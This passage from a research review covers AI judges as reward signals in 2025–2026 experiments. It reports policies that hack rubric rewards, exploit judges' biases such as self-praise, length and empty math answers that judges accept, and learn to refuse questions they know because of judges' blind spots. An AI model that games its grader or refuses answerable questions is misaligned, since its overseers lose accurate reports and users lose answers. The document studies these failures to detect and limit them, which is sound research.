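On the hard LLMBar pairs, where the judges' verdicts were right 46% of the time, the best classifier was right 85% of the time. Much of this accuracy could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer is right 80% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier was still right 69% of the time, compared with 51% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain some information about quality even when the verdict is wrong.

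They also tried removing the judges' internal representation of length. This eliminated the length bias, and even slightly reversed it, but agreement with human labels stayed the same.

The method needs human labels and access to the judge's weights, which rules out most commercial models. It helps mainly where appearance is misleading. On the ordinary human comparisons from Bai, Jones and colleagues, the classifier did slightly worse than averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of each pair. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest first checking how often length alone predicts the human labels, and reading the internal states if it does so at least 75% of the time. When judges graded single answers against a list of criteria, reading their internal states did not help. A classifier trained on other judges and applied to a new one without labels helped by 8 percentage points on LLMBar, but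 did not help on two other benchmarks.

This is the only study of remedies described here that also trained policies on the improved labels. The researchers labeled the same pairs in three ways and used DPO to train small policies on each version. They then measured how often each policy agreed with the human labels on other pairs from the same benchmark.

| Pairs and size of policy | Judge's verdicts | Labels from internal states | Human labels |
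|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 3 billion parameters | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion parameters | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 3 billion parameters | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

The large improvements are on LLMBar and are hard to interpret. The smaller policy was tested on only 80 pairs there. A policy that always preferred the shorter answer would score about 80%, almost exactly what the two policies trained on internal-state labels scored. The classifier that supplied those labels could use length, so these policies may have replaced the judge's preference for long answers with an equally undiscriminating preference for short ones. The experiment also tested only which of two existing answers each policy favored, not the answers it would write itself.

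## When the judge itself becomes the reward, and which of its errors the policy learns (2025 to 2026)

In Lee and colleagues' 2023 direct scoring experiment, a judge rated each answer during reinforcement learning, with no preference model in between. Many research groups have used this method since 2025, usually giving the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. The judge's errors then enter the reward directly. Experiments from 2026 show that a policy learns some of these errors quickly and others hardly at all.

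### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Reinforcement learning has been very effective in mathematics and programming, where software can check a final answer or run tests. Medical advice and scientific explanations can't be checked this way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a rubric splits quality into parts people can read and edit, whereas a single overall score leaves the standard implicit.

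*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common form of the reward, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

R(x,y) = Σ_k w_k s_k(x,y) / Σ_k w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. For "Why is the sea salty?", a rubric might give 5 points for explaining that rivers carry minerals into the sea, 3 for explaining that evaporation leaves the salt behind, and 2 for not claiming that the sea was always salty. An answer that explains the role of rivers, skips evaporation and avoids the false claim scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

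Constitutional AI also used written criteria, but its 16 principles were the same for every prompt, and the judge applied one at a time. A rubric is specific to one prompt, and the judge applies all of its criteria together.

### Working without a preference model

Scoring responses directly with the judge avoids the errors a preference model makes when it imitates the judge, as well as the need to retrain that model. It also lets a developer edit a criterion and use it in the next training step. A rubric can also give low scores to two wrong answers, which a comparison can't do.

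When the judge scores answers directly, it has to score every one the policy samples. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step takes 76,800 judgments, and another run of that size needs as many again. A preference model needs no further calls to the judge once it is trained. Direct scoring also loses the preference model's averaging over many pairs, so the policy immediately trains on each of the judge's random mistakes.

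Published work on rubric rewards now covers instruction following, creative writing, medicine and scientific assistance, but this is not evidence that the largest commercial developers have replaced preference models with direct scoring. In the 2026 experiments on judge rewards, researchers trained open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their papers don't report whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google still trains preference models on AI comparisons. Aouad and colleagues were still running scaling experiments on preference models in 2026, and a developer can use both methods for different tasks.

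### Rewards relative to a group

The 2026 experiments all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In place of PPO's value function, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result, A_i, is the answer's advantage. As in PPO, its sign decides whether the answer becomes more or less likely.

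When a judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and only one answer in a group of eight passes, GRPO assigns that answer an advantage of 2.47. If seven pass, each of them gets only 0.35. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy, apart from any KL penalty. GRPO therefore discards the information that all the answers were bad, even though the rubric scores had preserved it.

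Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores, which can enlarge a small bias. Suppose eight answers each deserve 0.80, but the judge gives 0.82 to the only one with a numbered list. Its advantage is again 2.47, as large as if it had been the only correct answer. Under the objective described earlier, which doesn't include this division, a bonus of 0.02 at β = 0.1 would raise the odds of a list by only about 22%. Division enlarges the bias most when the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality, and the same bonus hardly affects the advantages if quality varies widely.

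### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models from different developers graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but had no influence on training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

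With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's scores leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check. On medical questions, the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Some of that rise may be noise. Once a policy stops improving, few of its new credits are genuine, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of them even if the policy exploits nothing. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench when its run ended.

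The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

A stronger judge also cannot make up for something the rubric leaves out. When the three-model panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong medical judge to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

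The way the rubrics were weighted may explain the loss of quality. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, and only 9% to being correct or avoiding a fault. In the example about the sea, an answer that gives both explanations and adds three invented facts about whales would still earn full marks. The researchers didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence for this explanation is a correlation.

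AI judges often favor long answers, so this result is more convincing because the panel preferred the shorter ones. The result still depends on AI judges' verdicts, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

Developers can watch for such a divergence during training. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers, and records the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

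### A judge with a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody can separate the part of a judge's score that reflects quality from the part that reflects bias. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the score as a sum:

J(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + B(y) + ε

Here r_true is the reward the answer deserves, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. In this formulation, reward hacking means training in which the average B rises while the average r_true falls or stays level.

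The researchers planted a bias in the reward so they could observe the two parts separately. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second checked only for a chosen feature, and the reward rose by 0.5 if the feature was present. Both judges had 27 billion parameters, and the policy had 4 billion. The researchers tried four features (particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout) on two sets of prompts, one about following instructions and one medical.

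Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, but at very different times.

| Prompts and feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

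An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. Features associated with successful answers tended to start spreading sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality makes such a feature more frequent as a side effect, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. Similarly, a preference model can learn to reward lists because good answers often contain them. However, six runs are limited evidence, and the two slowest both involved self-praise, which may spread slowly for some other reason.

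The damage was large in some cases. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the plain judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which an AI judge compares answers, the policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the test's judge gave higher scores for the same habits. If so, a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have missed the problem.

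The planted bias was stronger than many natural ones would be. Its bonus was 0.5, equal to the rubric score above which the researchers counted a response as a success. Their "clean" judge had its own biases, which they treated as part of the true reward. They think hacking didn't occur in two settings because the features were too rare for the policy to find, but they didn't test this.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

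Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did test the role of rarity. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a flawed kind of answer only if the policy samples it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates, multiplied by the number of answers per step, the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

The policy is wrongly rewarded for a pattern N × p × a times per training step on average, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of answers that show the pattern, and a is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The second pattern would look riskier in an audit of the judge alone, but the policy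 is rewarded more often for the first.

The policy in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters and answered mathematics problems. The judge compared the policy's final answer with a reference solution and passed or failed it. The researchers tracked 14 patterns already known to fool such judges, all answers without real mathematical work. The untrained policy produced one of these in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so the researchers seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. By changing which patterns got the higher percentages, they could vary how often the policy sampled a pattern without changing how readily the judge accepted it.

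The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and a pattern took hold in 12 of them. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest sampling rate in 2. Exploitation also came sooner at higher exposure, after a number of steps roughly inversely proportional to the exposure. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, so the second pattern in the example would probably have stayed rare. This threshold comes from 300-step runs with this policy and isn't a general safety limit.

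A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (98% against 93%, weighting right and wrong answers equally). On hard prompts, however, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted some of the empty answers far more often.

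The researchers recorded their predictions before training, which makes the result stronger than a pattern found afterwards. They also ran six tests with only two seeded patterns each, chosen so that exposure would disagree with one of the simpler measures, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first every time. In four runs where they blocked one pattern by rule, exposure was right in three. However, the 12 runs with exploitation shared just three starting policies. Acceptance rate alone was also nearly as good as exposure at predicting which patterns would be exploited, so the advantage of exposure is mainly in predicting which comes first.

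Exposure is less predictive of what happens later. As the first pattern spreads through the policy's answers, most answers in each group pass at the same rate, and their advantage shrinks. A different pattern that the judge accepts more often can then overtake the first, if the policy still samples it. This happened in several runs, so removing the first loophole or waiting for a single one to appear is not enough to make a judge safe.

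### Hard prompts and unseeded policies

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, even patterns with an exposure of up to 9.4 did not spread. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard prompts, so an accepted answer got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of the answers to easy prompts, so the advantage there was only 0.7 to 0.8. An empty answer that passes on a hard prompt is often the only answer in its group that passes. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

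Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. The original policy produced these patterns so rarely that a judge accepting every one would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a policy already has bad habits, but not how often it would develop them unaided. Such habits could come from contaminated fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which fine-tuning data with about 1% cheating examples was enough for the cheating to resurface in reinforcement learning.

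### Mistakes about one answer and doubts about a kind of question

The patterns above worked on almost any problem, but many of a judge's errors are narrower, such as accepting one wrong date or rejecting one correct name. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked which of these errors affect a policy's answers to questions it never trained on. In 814 runs, they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

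Policies learned to exploit grader errors on individual answers, but only for the questions they trained on. The clearest test used an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of all wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorized which ones the grader accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted about 35%, the rate expected by chance. The policies learned these errors mostly by seeing the same question several times, so a developer with enough fresh prompts might avoid much of the problem even in training.

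A judge's correct knowledge hardly spread to new questions either. The untrained model, when it sampled 32 answers per question and abstained if they disagreed, chose which new questions to answer at least as well as policies trained with an answer key or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge. The graders' knowledge corrected about one extra answer in a hundred.

When a judge wrongly rejected answers to a whole kind of question, the effect did spread to questions outside training. The judges in this study gave each answer a probability of being correct, and the researchers set the threshold for passing. At the ordinary threshold of 50%, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that its policies almost never learned to abstain. At a stricter threshold of about 98%, it passed only about a third of the answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite giving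 it a 96% chance of being correct, and rejected correct answers about other former states for the same reason. On questions that had not appeared in training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with this stricter judge abstained for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, but still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

Only 12 of the 750 training questions asked for a former-state capital that the Llama model already knew. To test whether these had caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a grader that gave fixed verdicts and accepted as many answers as the answer key did, then varied only its verdicts on those 12. The policies refused 5% of the other former-state capitals they had known when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them. All three runs with the answers rejected had far higher refusal rates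 than the three with them accepted, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the affected policies correctly named more than nine in ten of the capitals they had refused to give, so they had retained the answers. Compared with equally strict graders that rejected correct answers at random, judges with blind spots only changed which questions the policies refused and didn't make them abstain more often overall. A standard test would therefore easily miss such a loss of correct answers.

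The policies were also stricter than their judges. At the strictest setting, the judges still accepted between 13% and 45% of the correct answers about former states, but the Llama policies refused at least 89% of them. The judges' tendency became nearly a rule in the policies, much as the small bonus for lists did in the earlier example.

Biases toward a certain form of answer also carried over to new questions. When a grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, policies gave longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. Length doesn't depend on the question, so a policy can give longer answers everywhere. The effect isn't always harmful. One judge led the Llama policy to answer in full sentences on one set of questions, and the policy then got right about a third of the answered questions it had previously got wrong.

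In these results, errors in individual verdicts have little effect on a policy's answers to new questions, as long as the errors are random rather than biased. But random rejections can still do harm when there are many of them. On one dataset, the answer key itself rejected more than a third of correct answers because of how they were worded, and in four of six runs the smaller policy ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

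### Juries of judges

Using several judges can reduce the effect of one judge's bias, but only if they make different errors. If five judges each wrongly reject 30% of correct answers, a majority vote will reject only 16% when their errors are independent, but still 30% when they all reject the same answers.

Yue and Vance found that their judges were closer to the second case, although the models came from different developers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three other judges they compared also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. They trained policies with a jury of five judges, which accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The jury was better than any single member at telling right answers from wrong, yet it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial training answers. After training, the policies refused to name 85% to 95% of the former-state capitals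 they had known.

This test used only the strictest setting, where any grader inevitably rejects many correct answers. A more lenient jury would have rejected two to four of the crucial answers, fewer than single judges did at a comparable setting, but the researchers didn't train with it. Juries may therefore help when a developer can accept a less strict setting. They are still a weak remedy for biases that most available judges share.

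For factual questions, a policy can sometimes be trained without a judge. Yue and Vance rewarded it for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples from the model before this training had agreed on, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. On average this worked as well as rewarding with the answer key, and the policies refused only about a tenth of the questions about capitals of former states. In one of six cases, the model was too confident in its wrong answers and needed a higher agreement threshold, which requires some labeled questions to set. The method only works when answers can match, so it can't choose between two essays or two replies to a worried patient.

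### From pass-or-fail rewards to preference models

None of these experiments trained a preference model on AI comparisons, so applying their results to that method is partly inference. Sampling should matter there too, because a policy can be rewarded only for answers it writes, whoever or whatever scores them. This qualifies the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(Δr/β) however rare the answer is. Suppose a pattern has a probability of one in ten million and an undeserved bonus of 2. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would produce it 98% of the time. Yet if its probability stayed at one in ten million, the chance of sampling it even once in 76,800 answers would be below 1%.

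A preference model adds another filter because it learns the judge's errors only from the pairs in its training data. Among 100,000 random pairs, a pattern found in 2% of answers would appear in only one of the two answers in about 3,900 pairs. For a pattern found in one answer in ten thousand, that number drops to about 20. The preference model is therefore unlikely to learn the judge's errors about very rare answers. It may still overrate such answers, but because it generalizes poorly to unfamiliar text. Mild biases toward common features such as length or lists pass through both filters easily and probably matter more.

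Blind spots may carry over less directly. If a judge scores every answer about former states too low, the difference between the two answers in a pair stays the same, and a preference model learns only from that difference. The low scores would matter when one answer names the capital and the other declines to. Soft labels would also help, because a 96% chance of being correct would still count strongly in an answer's favor instead of falling below a threshold and becoming a rejection. But a preference model trained on many pairs of answers and refusals could still learn to prefer refusals on certain topics. No one has yet run this experiment with the controls that Yue and Vance used.

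It is also unclear how well the findings apply to larger models and open-ended tasks. A larger policy might sample loopholes that the 1.5-billion-parameter one never produced. When Yue and Vance looked for blind spots in judgments of open-ended requests, the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category, so the researchers had nothing to train on. The best evidence that problems with direct judging persist beyond short answers comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that false credits grew at a similar rate in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

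The effect of sampling temperature is also an inference, since Lyu and colleagues sampled only at T = 1 and Yue and Vance only at T = 0.8. Exposure depends on how often the policy samples a pattern, and a lower temperature makes unlikely choices rarer. Suppose a pattern hinges on one token with a probability of 2% at T = 1, and a single alternative takes the other 98%. At T = 0.8 the token's probability falls to 0.8%, and at T = 1.2 it rises to 3.8%. With 256 answers per step and an acceptance rate of 60%, the exposure would be 1.2 rewards per step at T = 0.8, 3.1 at T = 1 and 5.8 at T = 1.2.

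A lower temperature might therefore delay the discovery of a loophole, but it would also make unusual good answers rarer. With a preference model, temperature has an effect earlier, when the policy generates the pairs. A higher temperature gives the judge more odd answers to compare. If the judge correctly rejects the bad ones, the preference model learns to score them low before the policy can exploit them; otherwise, it learns to reward them.
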